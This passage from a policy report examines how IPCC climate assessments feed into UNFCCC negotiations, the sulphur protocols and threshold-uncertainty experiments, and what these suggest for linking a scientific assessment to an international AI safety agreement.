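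A joint working group of SBSTA and IPCC officers coordinates between sessions. For example, the two chairs convened it online on 4 June 2025 to review the progress of the seventh assessment and the plans for that month's negotiations. The group, which the secretariat's note calls "an informal space", does not negotiate findings or commission reports. Its main use seems to be that officers can warn one another early about upcoming deadlines or questions.

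The convention also contributes money to the IPCC. Its draft budget for 2026 and 2027 included a grant of €244,755 a year. The IPCC's trust fund also receives contributions from member governments, WMO and UNEP, so the grant gives the conference little financial influence over the panel.

### Asking the IPCC for work

Either the conference or SBSTA can invite the IPCC to study a question. The IPCC's plenary, made up of the panel's member governments, decides whether to accept and what the report will cover. Questions can also reach the authors less formally. Before its fifth assessment, the IPCC invited the parties to submit scientific and technical questions for it to consider, according to a UNFCCC session report.

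Governments sometimes disagree in the IPCC about requests they made as parties to the convention. *IPCC's 7th assessment cycle to deliver product on adaptation* (Bose, 2024) describes one such case, from the panel's meeting in Istanbul in January 2024. Members argued over how to respond to requests from the climate talks about adaptation, including guidelines and measures of progress. They eventually agreed to update the IPCC's 1994 technical guidelines in a separate publication, which would go through approval together with the next report on impacts.

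### The expert dialogue on 2 °C

The parties tried a more direct form of contact between 2013 and 2015. In Copenhagen in 2009, they had failed to agree on a goal of limiting global warming to 2 °C above pre-industrial levels. They adopted the goal a year later in Cancún, but only on condition that they would review it periodically, preferably in step with the IPCC's assessments (Fischlin 2016, *A new science-policy interface*). They also agreed that the first review would consider a stricter limit of 1.5 °C.

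In the review, a "structured expert dialogue" would first establish the facts, and then a group of negotiators from the convention's two subsidiary bodies would decide what to recommend. The conference chose the main sources in advance, including all three volumes of the IPCC's fifth assessment, its synthesis report, and reports from UN agencies and regional organizations.

The UNFCCC's *Report on the structured expert dialogue on the 2013–2015 review* (2015) describes how the dialogue worked. Between June 2013 and February 2015, 53 experts gave 60 presentations and another 20 joined the discussions. Thirty of the experts came from the IPCC. The organizers prepared 90 guiding questions, using written submissions from governments and observers. Delegates then asked about 260 more and received more than 330 answers. Anyone could follow the sessions online.

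Chris Field of the IPCC told the first session that science alone could not determine what counts as "dangerous" interference with the climate, which the convention exists to prevent. Governments would also have to decide which impacts to avoid, with what probability, for whom, and in what sort of future world. Unlike a written report, the format let delegates ask authors questions and follow up on the answers, for example about what half a degree would mean for fisheries or for farmers in sub-Saharan Africa.

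In their final report, the two facilitators, Fischlin and Zou Ji of China, rejected the idea of 2 °C as a "guardrail" below which everyone would be safe. They proposed treating it as a "defence line" and said less warming would be preferable. They described the science on a 1.5 °C limit as "less robust" and listed a better assessment of it among the topics needing more research. They added that governments might still choose, as a precaution, to keep warming as far below 2 °C as possible.

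Fischlin writes that the report served as a basis for the negotiations on the Paris Agreement. Climate Action Network's *Remember the Science* (2015), a campaigners' newsletter, reported that in June 2015 Saudi Arabia and others had sidelined an agreement to inform the group negotiating the new treaty of the report's conclusions. These accounts can both be true, because the report was public and many of the same governments took part in both processes. But if the newsletter is right, objectors could stop the parties from even formally forwarding a report they had all commissioned.

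The Paris Agreement of December 2015 set the goal of holding warming "well below 2 °C" and pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C. The last message of the dialogue used similar wording, mentioning a buffer zone "keeping warming well below 2 °C". However, small island states had demanded a 1.5 °C limit for years and would have done so without the dialogue, so its influence on the goal is uncertain. It is more certain that the dialogue gave every delegation the same account of the evidence shortly before the decision.

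### The request for a report on 1.5 °C

The Paris conference had adopted an aim that was under-researched, according to its own expert dialogue. In the decision accompanying the agreement, the conference asked the IPCC for the special report on 1.5 °C, to cover emission pathways as well as impacts. The parties had scheduled a discussion of their collective progress for 2018, so they requested the report for the same year.

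The IPCC accepted the invitation and drew up its own outline, which widened the subject to include sustainable development and efforts to eradicate poverty. Many developing countries wanted these covered alongside the emission figures. Researchers had relatively few studies comparing 1.5 °C with 2 °C at that point, and the invitation led them to produce more by giving them a reason and a deadline.

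The panel delivered the report in October 2018. At the next climate conference, governments argued over whether to welcome it, which the invitation had not required them to do.

States chose the 1.5 °C goal first and then asked the IPCC what it would involve, whereas the usual picture is that experts identify a danger and politicians then set a limit. Hughes gives the goal as the best-known example of an idea that came from the negotiations and that the IPCC then had to evaluate. In such cases, IPCC authors may come under pressure to show that a politically important target is achievable, but an assessment of a target that governments have already adopted has an obvious audience.

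### The global stocktake

The Paris Agreement replaced occasional reviews with a permanent one, a stocktake every five years. Article 14 requires the parties to conduct it "in the light of equity and the best available science". Each country sets its own emissions target, so the stocktake is the parties' main occasion for considering whether the national plans together are enough to meet the agreement's goals.

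The first global stocktake ran from 2021 to 2023 and began with collecting information. Experts and delegates then discussed that information in a technical phase, with the IPCC's latest reports as a designated source. Ministers took over for the political phase, which ended at the Dubai conference in December 2023.

The Dubai decision uses two figures from the IPCC's sixth assessment. In it, governments recognized that limiting warming to 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot requires cutting global emissions by 43 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2035, compared with 2019. They also called for a transition away from fossil fuels in energy systems. They did not divide the cuts among themselves or require any country to adopt 43 per cent as its own target.

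Scientific assessment had a formal role in reviews under the convention before the stocktake, so Hughes slightly overstates the case in arguing that IPCC reports had no formal function of this kind until then. Article 4 of the 1992 convention, reproduced in the United Nations University's *The climate change convention*, required the conference to review developed countries' commitments "in the light of the best available scientific information and assessment", first at its first conference and again by the end of 1998. The fifth assessment was also a named input to the review of the 2 °C goal. The Paris Agreement added a fixed cycle with no end date, covering all countries and not only the rich ones.

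The cycle has not ended arguments about procedure. In June 2025 the parties were still negotiating how to run future stocktakes, working from a draft that they agreed had no formal status and contained "divergent views". They have also disagreed about whether the IPCC should finish its seventh assessment in time for the second stocktake, in 2028.

### Counting emissions with IPCC methods

The closest routine connection between the two bodies is in how countries count their emissions. Under Article 4 of the convention, every party must publish an inventory of its greenhouse gas emissions, "using comparable methodologies to be agreed upon by the Conference of the Parties". The IPCC writes these methods, and the parties agree to use them. The rules that the parties to the Paris Agreement adopted in Katowice, Poland, in 2018 require all countries to use the IPCC's 2006 guidelines.

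Few governments can measure emissions at every chimney and farm, so the simplest methods multiply the amount of an activity by an average emission rate. If a country has ten million cattle and each releases 100 kilograms of methane a year, its inventory will show one million tonnes of methane from cattle. The guidelines provide default rates for countries that lack measurements, and more demanding methods for those with better data.

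The IPCC held a workshop in Baku in September 2024 on linking its inventory software to the online tool that countries use to report under the Paris Agreement, according to the IPCC's *Matters related to UNFCCC* (2025).

The country must then convert the million tonnes into carbon dioxide equivalent using methane's global warming potential, which Scholes and colleagues call an agreed "exchange rate" between gases. The IPCC has revised this value several times as researchers improved their estimates of how long methane lasts and how strongly it warms the planet compared with carbon dioxide.

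| IPCC assessment | Value for methane over 100 years | One million tonnes of methane, in CO2 equivalent | Where states used the value | Who adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second (1995) | 21 | 21 million tonnes | Kyoto Protocol, first period, 2008–2012 | Conference of the parties, Kyoto, 1997 |
| Fourth (2007) | 25 | 25 million tonnes | Kyoto Protocol, second period, 2013–2020 | Parties to the Kyoto Protocol, Durban, 2011 |
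| Fifth (2013) | 28 | 28 million tonnes | Reports under the Paris Agreement | Parties to the Paris Agreement, Katowice, 2018 |

The same herd of cattle thus counts for a third more under the Paris rules than it did in the first Kyoto period.

A higher value for methane can make a target easier to meet. Suppose a country emits 50 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and one million tonnes of methane, and then halves its methane. With a value of 21, its total falls from 71 to 60.5 million tonnes, a cut of about 15 per cent. With a value of 28, it falls from 78 to 64 million, or about 18 per cent. The country gets more credit for the same reduction, provided that it recalculates the starting year with the new value. A country whose methane emissions are growing would be worse off with the higher value.

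Governments therefore kept control of the timing. Under Article 5 of the Kyoto Protocol, a revised value could apply only to commitment periods that the parties adopted after the revision. The fourth assessment put methane at 25 before the first period began, but states kept using 21 until it ended. The third assessment's value of 23 was never used in the Kyoto accounts. The numbers were slightly out of date as a result, but states could be sure that a new scientific paper would not change a deal they had already made. Negotiators who wanted to write an AI assessor's risk scale or testing method into an agreement would face the same choice between current science and stable obligations.

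People can also keep using old values out of habit. The 2021 handbook by Scholes and colleagues still lists methane at 21, in a table that cites the IPCC's 2013 report as its source.

The choice of 100 years is partly political. Methane warms strongly but breaks down within a couple of decades, so a shorter horizon gives it a much higher value. The fifth assessment gave it a value of 84 over 20 years, at which the cattle would count for 84 million tonnes. IPCC experts told the structured dialogue that no single measure could compare all the consequences of different emissions, and that the choice of measure depended on policy goals and time horizon. The panel calculates the values for each horizon, and the parties choose which horizon to use.

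### What a finding cannot do by itself

The climate treaties have request, review and reference links, all in regular use, but no decision link. Article 4 of the convention comes closest to one. After reviewing the commitments, the conference "shall take appropriate action, which may include the adoption of amendments". The parties must hold the review and respond to it, but they decide what response is appropriate.

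Article 4 scheduled two reviews. At the first, in Berlin in 1995, the parties concluded that the existing commitments were inadequate and opened the negotiations that led to the Kyoto Protocol. At the second, in 1998, they could not agree on any conclusion, and in later years they repeatedly put the item on the agenda and then set it aside. The scientific case for action had become stronger between the two reviews, since the IPCC had published its second assessment, but the politics had worsened, in particular the dispute over whether developing countries should take on commitments too.

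The Paris Agreement leaves even more to each government. The stocktake's outcome is to "inform" countries as they update their plans, "in a nationally determined manner". Countries must submit a new plan every five years, whether or not the IPCC has found anything new.

The IPCC's sixth assessment revised methane's warming value again in 2021, giving separate figures for methane from fossil fuels and from other sources. But countries' emissions accounts do not change until the parties to the climate convention adopt the new figures.

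## Whether shared science brings governments to agreement

The case for linking an assessment to an AI safety agreement rests on four claims:

1. Governments disagree partly about facts, such as how dangerous a given kind of AI system is.
2. A joint assessment can narrow this disagreement.
3. The disagreement is one of the things that stop governments from acting together.
4. A formal link helps more than publishing the report and leaving governments to read it.

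The argument fails if any of these is false. For example, if governments understand the dangers well but each would rather win a race, a better report will not change their minds. Most of the evidence comes from environmental treaties and laboratory games, because the AI assessments are too recent to have much of a record.

### Facts and interests in the dispute over AI

Governments can make general promises about AI without shared science. States agreed on the AI commitments in the Global Digital Compact before the UN had a scientific panel on AI. Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* therefore overstates the need for technical consensus when it calls it "a necessary prerequisite for any global commitment" to protect people from AI. But a detailed commitment, such as a limit on a model's capabilities, probably does require at least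 a common definition and a common test.

Governments lack facts about what current AI systems can do. Pouget and colleagues point out that nobody systematically collects or publishes this information, and that companies closely guard much of the data. Two governments with different access to the laboratories can therefore honestly disagree about the same model.

Governments also want different things. Pouget and colleagues warn that a report only on the risks of advanced AI could frustrate countries that worry more about missing out on the technology, including China, France and many poor countries. Global Observatory adds that countries differ in how much risk they will tolerate for the sake of innovation. It also says they differ in how exposed they are, since a country that uses little AI faces little risk. The point about exposure is doubtful, because criminals abroad can use AI against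 that country's banks and hospitals. If its ministers believe they are safe, an assessment could correct them, which might change the policy they want.

A change of position within one country helps show whether governments disagree over facts or interests. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) contrasts two speeches that American vice presidents gave at AI summits. In 2023 Kamala Harris promised to address the full range of AI risks, including threats to humanity. In 2025 J.D. Vance said, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety". The first full International AI Safety Report had come out weeks before Vance spoke, and the evidence of risk had not weakened since 2023. The position more likely changed because a new administration had different priorities.

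Even if governments agreed on all the facts, they would still dispute who should bear the burden of acting on them. Suppose the United States and China accepted the same estimate of the computing power at which training a model becomes dangerous. A cap at that level would probably restrict the United States more, because it has far more of the world's computing power. China might then favour the cap and the United States oppose it.

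### Experts who change what governments want

A government may not know where its interests lie until experts explain how a problem works. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on the subject, based a theory of international cooperation on this idea. It centres on the "epistemic community", a network of experts who share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy goal. In this theory, ministers facing a complex problem turn to these experts, whose roles include explaining cause and effect, helping states identify their interests, proposing policies and picking out the points that matter in a negotiation.

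Unlike an epistemic community, an assessment panel may not pursue a policy goal. But the same people often belong to both, and a panel gives them a regular audience of officials.

Haas's theory has also been applied to national security, where governments are usually least willing to trust outsiders. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traces how American strategists and scientists developed the idea that two enemies could both become safer by limiting their nuclear weapons. The idea spread to the Soviet Union and helped to shape the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. These strategists and scientists belonged to different factions that had some common ground against shared rivals, so experts may not need to agree on everything to be influential. That is encouraging for AI, where researchers disagree about a great deal.

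Adler also describes a "political selection" of ideas, which raises a problem for the theory. If ministers choose the experts whose advice suits them, the experts' apparent influence partly results from the interests they are supposed to have shaped. Research has done little to settle this. Cross (2013) complains in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that the concept had hardly developed since 1992 and that most studies looked narrowly at groups of scientists in single cases. A single case rarely shows what governments would have done without the experts.

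### Which assessments had influence

*Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments* (Clark, Mitchell and Cash, 2006) introduces a book in which a team of researchers compared assessments of climate change, biodiversity, water and air pollution. The team first looked for cases in which an assessment led governments to adopt policies they would not otherwise have adopted. Because effects can be slow and indirect, it later widened its definition of influence to include changes in who takes part in a debate, what they want and which options they discuss. The wider definition is more realistic, but it makes it easier to find some influence in almost any case.

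At first the researchers expected the content of the reports and the links between assessors and users to explain most of the variation. They concluded that in almost every case they should instead have been studying the process by which scientists, officials and others gathered data, argued and learned from one another before and after publication. Liliana Andonova's chapter, for example, examines assessments that the European Union and the World Bank commissioned in Poland and Bulgaria. Andonova attributes the two countries' different responses to differences in how the assessors worked, from collecting the data to producing the final reports. To have influence, an assessment also had to seem relevant, credible and fair to its users, though meeting all three conditions did not guarantee influence.

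The same assessment can persuade some governments and leave others indifferent. In his chapter, Frank Biermann finds that global assessments of climate and biodiversity had much less influence in India than in developed countries. The US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, concluded more generally that such assessments matter less to decision-makers in developing countries. They cite Biermann for this, so their conclusion adds little independent evidence. If the pattern is general, a panel that reports to all UN members will have the most difficulty influencing developing countries, which make up most of its audience.

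Clark and colleagues say they chose their cases to explore ideas, not to test hypotheses. They also report that sceptical scholars of international relations expect governments to distrust foreign information because other governments use it to gain an advantage. This distrust is a particular problem for AI because laboratories in two rival countries produce much of the evidence.

### Experiments with known and unknown danger points

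Governments that agree about a danger may still fail to act, since each can gain by leaving the work to the others. Economists call this free riding. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg used laboratory games to study whether better science can overcome it.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had students in groups of ten decide how much to contribute towards avoiding a loss that would hit all of them. Most groups avoided the loss when players knew how much the group had to contribute, but cooperation collapsed when they did not. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference.

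Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then tested how precise the knowledge has to be. They recruited 500 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and again formed groups of ten. Each player received €11 to spend on poker chips, which represented cuts in emissions. A player could buy ten chips at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip a player bought paid all ten players 5 cents each. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every player lost €15, partly from a separate €20 that players could not spend on chips.

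Before buying, the players proposed a group target and made nonbinding pledges about what each would contribute. The researchers told some groups that the threshold was 150 chips. They gave other groups only a range of equally likely values, and a computerized wheel picked the threshold after everyone had paid.

| What players knew about the threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who contributed at least what they had pledged |
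|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| Between 145 and 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| Between 140 and 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| Between 135 and 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| Between 100 and 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

When the range was 145 to 155, the six groups that were not certain to avoid the loss still had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding it. When the range was 140 to 160, no group avoided it.

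Arithmetic explains the sudden collapse. Suppose the group's total is already within the range and a player is considering one more €1 chip. If the range is 10 chips wide, the chip raises the chance of avoiding the loss by a tenth, which is worth €1.50 to that player. With the 5-cent payment, the player gets €1.55 for €1. If the range is 20 chips wide, the chip raises the chance by only a twentieth, and the player gets 80 cents for €1. A selfish player will not buy the chip, although it is worth €8 to the group.

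Cooperation can sustain itself only if the range is no wider than X ÷ (c − b), where X is each player's loss, c is the cost of an expensive chip and b is the payment each player receives per chip. Here the limit is 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8 chips. If a scientist narrowed the range from 100 chips to 20, that would remove four-fifths of the uncertainty, but selfish players would still have no reason to pay.

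The formula also suggests other ways for assessors to help. In the model, if each player stood to lose €150, players could still cooperate with a range of up to 158 chips. Cheaper chips would also allow a wider range. Evidence that a disaster would be much worse than governments had thought, or that a safeguard costs much less, could therefore support an agreement even if the danger point remained uncertain.

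These players made a single decision, whereas governments meet repeatedly. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested whether better information partway through a longer game could still help a group succeed. They put 240 people in groups of six and gave each player $40. Players could pay into a common account over ten rounds, and if the total fell short of the threshold, they lost 90 per cent of their remaining money.

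Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it was between $0 and $240, and after five rounds some of them received an unexpected update that narrowed the range. The table shows how many groups paid at least $120, which was also the average threshold in the groups that were uncertain of it.

| Information about the threshold | Average total contribution | Groups that paid at least $120 |
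|---|---|---|
| Exactly $120 from the start | $119.00 | 9 of 10 |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101.40 | 3 of 10 |
| Narrowed to $84–$156 halfway | $109.40 | 4 of 10 |
| Narrowed to $108–$132 halfway | $124.20 | 7 of 10 |

The most precise update clearly raised contributions, but the rise from three successful groups to seven could be due to chance because so few groups took part. Only two of the ten groups with the precise update paid the $132, just $22 a player, that would have guaranteed their safety. Hurlstone and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people cooperated more with an uncertain threshold than with no threshold, so a vague warning may still be worth having.

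In some ways, these games make cooperation look easier than it is. All the players believed the researchers, and nobody could gain by being the first to pass the danger point. A government, however, may hope that reaching a dangerous AI capability first will bring it a lasting military or commercial advantage. But governments can also inspect and penalize one another, which the players could not do. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend such enforcement where a danger point is uncertain, and cite the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol on ozone.

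### Looking for a danger point in AI

Many proposed AI treaties would regulate any model whose training uses more than a set amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found proposed limits ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousand-fold difference. The limits are meant to mark where oversight begins, and cautious authors choose low ones, so the range does not directly measure scientific uncertainty. But nobody has shown that models become dangerous at any particular point within that range.

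Any such limit would also have to change, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scholefield and colleagues cite one recommendation to revise it every couple of months.

Assessors could instead look for a danger point in what a model can do. Scholefield and colleagues describe testing for dangerous capabilities as an immature science, in which slightly rewording a question can change the result. They also cite the researcher Righetti's argument that the tests are better at ruling out danger than at establishing it. A model that cannot answer questions about biology is unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon, but one that answers them well may not be much help either. Righetti suggests first deciding what result would convince policymakers, then designing a test that could produce it, such as a randomized trial of whether a model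 enables non-experts to make a biological weapon.

A trial like this might locate a danger point for one specific threat, and governments could then build a commitment around it. It's much harder to think of an experiment that would show when people will lose control of an AI system. An assessor may be able to report only that this risk grows as systems become more capable, and the games suggest that such a warning will not stop free riding.

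AI also differs from the games in how countries' efforts add up. In the games, only the total contribution mattered, so a generous player could make up for one who gave little. If a single developer can build a catastrophic system, extra caution in one country cannot compensate for recklessness in another. Knowing exactly where the danger point lies would then protect people only if every state able to reach it stayed short of it, so states would also need a way to check that the others were doing so.

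### Sulphur in Europe, 1985 and 1994

European governments have reached agreements on sulphur pollution both with and without a shared scientific model. Sulphur from power stations drifted across borders and acidified lakes and soils, especially in Scandinavia. In 1979 the affected states adopted a framework agreement, the Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution. West Germany resisted strict controls until 1982, when it began to support them after scientists reported widespread damage to German forests. This is close to what Haas describes, since new facts seem to have changed a government's view of its interests, though the rise of the Green party also encouraged the change.

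The first sulphur protocol, which 21 states signed in Helsinki in 1985, required every party to cut its sulphur emissions, or the amount that crossed its borders, by at least 30 per cent from 1980 levels by 1993. Negotiators chose the number because it was simple and enough governments would accept it, although no one had calculated that it would save the lakes. Britain, Poland and the United States did not join, and Britain argued that the science did not justify the figure.

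Negotiators used a computer model called RAINS for the second protocol, signed in Oslo in 1994. The model came from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, which had members from both sides of the Cold War. RAINS combined estimates of each country's emissions, where the wind carried them, how much acid the soils and waters in each area could absorb without harm, and what cuts would cost each country. It could then search for the cheapest set of national cuts that would reduce pollution to a chosen level.

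As a simplified example, suppose two countries each emit one million tonnes of sulphur a year. A quarter of the first country's sulphur lands on sensitive lakes, but only a twentieth of the second country's does. If both cut emissions by 30 per cent, they remove 600,000 tonnes and keep 90,000 tonnes out of the lakes. The first country could achieve the same protection alone by cutting 360,000 tonnes. The two governments cannot use the model to determine whether the second country should help pay for that cut.

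The Oslo protocol therefore set different targets for different countries. Germany was to cut its emissions by 83 per cent from 1980 levels by 2000, Britain by 50 per cent and Spain by 35 per cent, while Greece did not have to cut at all. Governments still bargained over the results, and Britain got until 2010 to reach its full cut of 80 per cent, but this time both Britain and Poland signed.

Governments did not need a shared model to agree or to act. The parties to the 1985 protocol set their target without one, and together they cut their emissions by more than half by 1993. The model was useful for deciding how much each country should do, because it gave governments a common basis for unequal targets. Its cost estimates probably mattered as much as its environmental science.

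By 1994, communist governments had also fallen, much of Eastern Europe's heavy industry had collapsed, and Britain was replacing coal with gas. In the book that Clark and colleagues introduce, Stacy VanDeveer largely credits political change, not better assessments, for the growing influence of acid rain science in Central and Eastern Europe. But in the same book, Noelle Eckley Selin finds that assessments of long-lasting toxic chemicals under the convention significantly influenced later global negotiations, although the assessments covered only Europe and North America.

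### Stronger climate science and rising emissions

In 1990 the IPCC could not yet say whether people had caused the observed warming. Its second assessment, in 1995, found "a discernible human influence", and its sixth, in 2021, called that influence "unequivocal". Over roughly the same period, the world's annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than 60 per cent, from about 23 billion tonnes to more than 37 billion.

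This record shows that agreement on the main facts is not enough, but it does not show that the assessments were useless. Governments adopted the UNFCCC, the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, emissions have fallen in many rich countries, and the global total might have risen faster without the IPCC.

Barrett and Dannenberg think agreement depends on knowing where the tipping points are, which scientists cannot say exactly, even though they are sure that people are warming the planet. They cite a very wide estimate for the polar ice sheets, which could tip somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air. Hurlstone and colleagues also compare countries under the Paris Agreement to players facing an uncertain threshold, who proposed ambitious targets, pledged less than those targets and paid even less.

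The explanation is plausible, but the researchers developed it after the climate talks had disappointed, so the record does not test it independently. Cost is an obvious alternative explanation. Sulphur came largely from power stations, which could install filters or burn cleaner fuel, and much of the damage appeared nearby within years. Carbon dioxide comes from nearly every part of the economy, and much of the harm falls on other countries and later generations. The most advanced AI resembles sulphur in that only a few companies produce it, which would make an agreement easier to monitor. But governments expect far more from AI than they did from high-sulphur coal, so giving some of it up would be harder.

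### What a formal link could add

None of this research isolates the effect of a formal link, because nobody has compared the same assessment with and without one. Some of the most influential work had no such link. The American arms control experts did not report to a treaty body, and the Villach workshop took place before the climate convention existed. Wendy Torrance, another contributor to the book, attributes Villach's unusual success to both the content of the assessment and the politics of the time.

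The sulphur negotiations are the best evidence for a link. The institute that built the RAINS model was independent but, as Clark and colleagues note, had close ties to the convention. Negotiators could ask the modellers what a proposed target would mean for each country and then revise it, which they could not have done with a one-off report. Clark and colleagues' advice to assessors, such as involving the people affected and building influence over time, is also easier to follow when experts and officials meet regularly.

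Linking a scientific assessment to international agreements cannot make up for a lack of consensus among experts. Bommasani distinguishes collecting evidence from forming a consensus about it. In 2025, before the UN AI Panel existed, Bommasani judged that AI had no proper mechanism for forming a consensus. Bommasani wanted NeurIPS, the field's leading research conference, to build one by bringing researchers together to argue about specific questions, and to report any disagreement that remained.

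The experiments suggest that governments may also benefit from considering a scientific report together. All the players received the same information at the same time, and each knew that the others had it. A government that reads a published report on its own cannot tell whether its rivals accept the findings. If states had to consider the report together and say publicly which findings they accepted, each would have a better idea of what the others believed. The players also announced what they would contribute before they paid, and when the threshold was known, almost all of them contributed what they had announced. The reporting link at the Global Dialogue provides the shared information but does not include such announcements.

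## When to assess and how often

Governments that want to link an assessment to an agreement have to decide whether the assessment should come before the agreement, and whether later assessments should be ready in time for the agreement's scheduled reviews.

### Before or after the agreement

The IPCC's first assessment came before the climate negotiations and took 21 months from the panel's first meeting in November 1988. Governments took only seven months to agree on the timetable, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A: Why the standoff between nations over the next IPCC reports matters*. There was no climate treaty yet, so no state could tell exactly what burden a finding would place on it.

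An early assessment gives negotiators common facts and definitions, but the assessors have to guess which questions will matter. States that agree first can ask more precise questions, as they did when they asked the IPCC about 1.5 °C of warming. European governments combined the two approaches on sulphur. They signed a general convention in 1979, agreed to a simple uniform cut in 1985 and set targets based on a shared model in 1994.

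Scientific assessments of AI already exist, but there is no broad safety agreement. The risk is that governments will treat each forthcoming report as a reason to delay one. They could avoid this by agreeing first on general duties, such as reporting serious incidents, and setting technical limits after assessors have studied them.

### Two calendars that do not match

The IPCC publishes a full assessment every five to seven years, while the Paris Agreement's global stocktake, its review of collective progress, takes place every five years. If the IPCC published exactly every seven years, and an assessment and a stocktake coincided in year 0, the latest assessment would be five, three, one, six, four and two years old at the next six stocktakes. The two would next coincide in year 35.

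IPCC members noticed the problem in 2017. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, a report for the advocacy group Third World Network, lists the three solutions they considered:

- shortening the assessment cycle to five years
- lengthening it to ten years, with an update halfway through
- keeping a seven-year cycle and writing special reports for the stocktakes

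The group that studied these options could not agree on one. The sixth assessment was finished in time for the first stocktake anyway, so governments could leave the question open until the seventh.

### The dispute over the seventh assessment

The IPCC's seventh assessment (AR7) began in July 2023. Its three main volumes cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and ways to cut emissions. Governments have argued since January 2024 about whether all three volumes should appear before the second stocktake ends in November 2028.

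| IPCC session | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Istanbul, January 2024 | Final synthesis report due by late 2029; no dates for the three main volumes |
| Sofia, summer 2024 | No agreement on a proposal to finish the volumes between May and August 2028 |
| Hangzhou, February 2025 | Agreement on the volumes' outlines, but not on their dates |
| Lima, October 2025 | No agreement on a slower schedule, ending in September 2028; permission to continue work in 2026 |
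| Bangkok, March 2026 | No decision |
| Addis Ababa, October 2026 | Four possible schedules; session suspended without dates or a budget |
| Online, December 2026 | Budget for 2027; dates deferred to a meeting in Singapore in March 2027 |

Most governments, including EU members, Britain, many small island states and many of the poorest countries, wanted the volumes in 2028. Australia said in Lima that IPCC reports help countries with few climate scientists of their own to take part in international meetings, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27–30 October 2025* (2025). Before the Addis Ababa session, ministers from 35 mostly European and small island countries warned against separating UN climate policy from the IPCC's evidence, according to AFP's *IPCC Urges End To Deadlock Over Climate Science Reports* (2026).

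India, Saudi Arabia, Russia, China and Kenya were among the countries that asked for more time. They said officials in developing countries would have to review several long drafts in quick succession, sometimes two at once. Kenya added that its researchers needed longer to publish work that the IPCC could then assess. India called the stocktake "extraneous" to the IPCC, and Russia suggested asking the climate conference to postpone the stocktake instead.

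The concern about capacity is reasonable, but many governments with even fewer officials supported the earlier dates. The group of least developed countries called the delay a betrayal of vulnerable nations, according to Down To Earth's *IPCC fails to agree on climate science report timeline for sixth time* (2026). Zambia thought the IPCC could meet the 2028 deadline and still include everyone if it avoided overlapping reviews and guaranteed support for developing countries.

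The two sides also disagreed about whether the 2028 schedule was rushed. India said it was tighter than those of the fifth and sixth assessments, while Antigua and Barbuda said that a cycle of about six and a half years was consistent with them. Both have a point, because they were measuring different things. The full cycle, including the synthesis report, would last almost as long as the fifth. But the last of the three main volumes would appear about five years and two months after the cycle began, compared with about five years for the fourth assessment, six for the fifth and six and a half for the sixth. The proposed pace was therefore fast but not unprecedented.

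In Addis Ababa, negotiators reduced seven possible schedules to the four below, which Bomzan lists.

| Physical science | Impacts | Cutting emissions | All before the stocktake ends? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | Yes |
| May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | Yes |
| May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | No |
| May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | No |

Under every schedule, the volume on physical science would be ready before the stocktake ends. The dispute is over the volumes on impacts and on cutting emissions, which bear more directly on what governments should do and who should pay. Even the faster schedules would deliver them after the stocktake's technical phase, which runs from June 2027 to June 2028. Ministers could still use them in the political phase, but experts and delegates would have missed the chance to go through them together first.

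### Who gains from a late report

The IPCC decides by consensus, so governments that want a later date can get one by withholding agreement. IPCC chair Jim Skea told Carbon Brief in the spring of 2026 that planning one year at a time had worked so far because the competing schedules were similar in their early stages. The dates of author meetings and reviews would diverge in 2027, so he wanted a decision by the end of 2026.

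The IPCC missed that deadline. On 4 December 2026, its members agreed on a budget that lets work continue but again deferred talks on the timetable. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reported that Robert Vautard, co-chair of the physical science group, called the IPCC's press release "optimistic" and even "misleading". Vautard said work could continue, but under very difficult conditions. If Skea's earlier estimate was right, the governments that wanted a later report may already have got their way without persuading the others.

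Some observers believe this was the aim. Three delegates told Climate Home News that China and some other relatively wealthy developing countries wanted to keep the new reports out of the stocktake because the findings would increase pressure on them to cut emissions. The researcher Kari de Pryck saw clear obstruction but also legitimate concerns about inclusion. Merner (2025), in *Reflections from the IPCC Plenary in Lima on the Road to COP30*, likewise thought that some countries had genuine concerns while others seemed to be stalling. Outsiders can't easily tell these motives apart, since a government can sincerely want more time and also benefit from the delay.

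Much of the governments' dispute is over the stocktake. In Bangkok, Saudi Arabia, India and Russia asked for IPCC rules that would protect the timing of reports from "external factors", according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC: ‘Frustrating and disappointing’ meeting leaves AR7 timeline in deadlock* (2026). A review date makes an assessment more useful, but it also gives any state that expects unwelcome findings a reason to delay the assessment.

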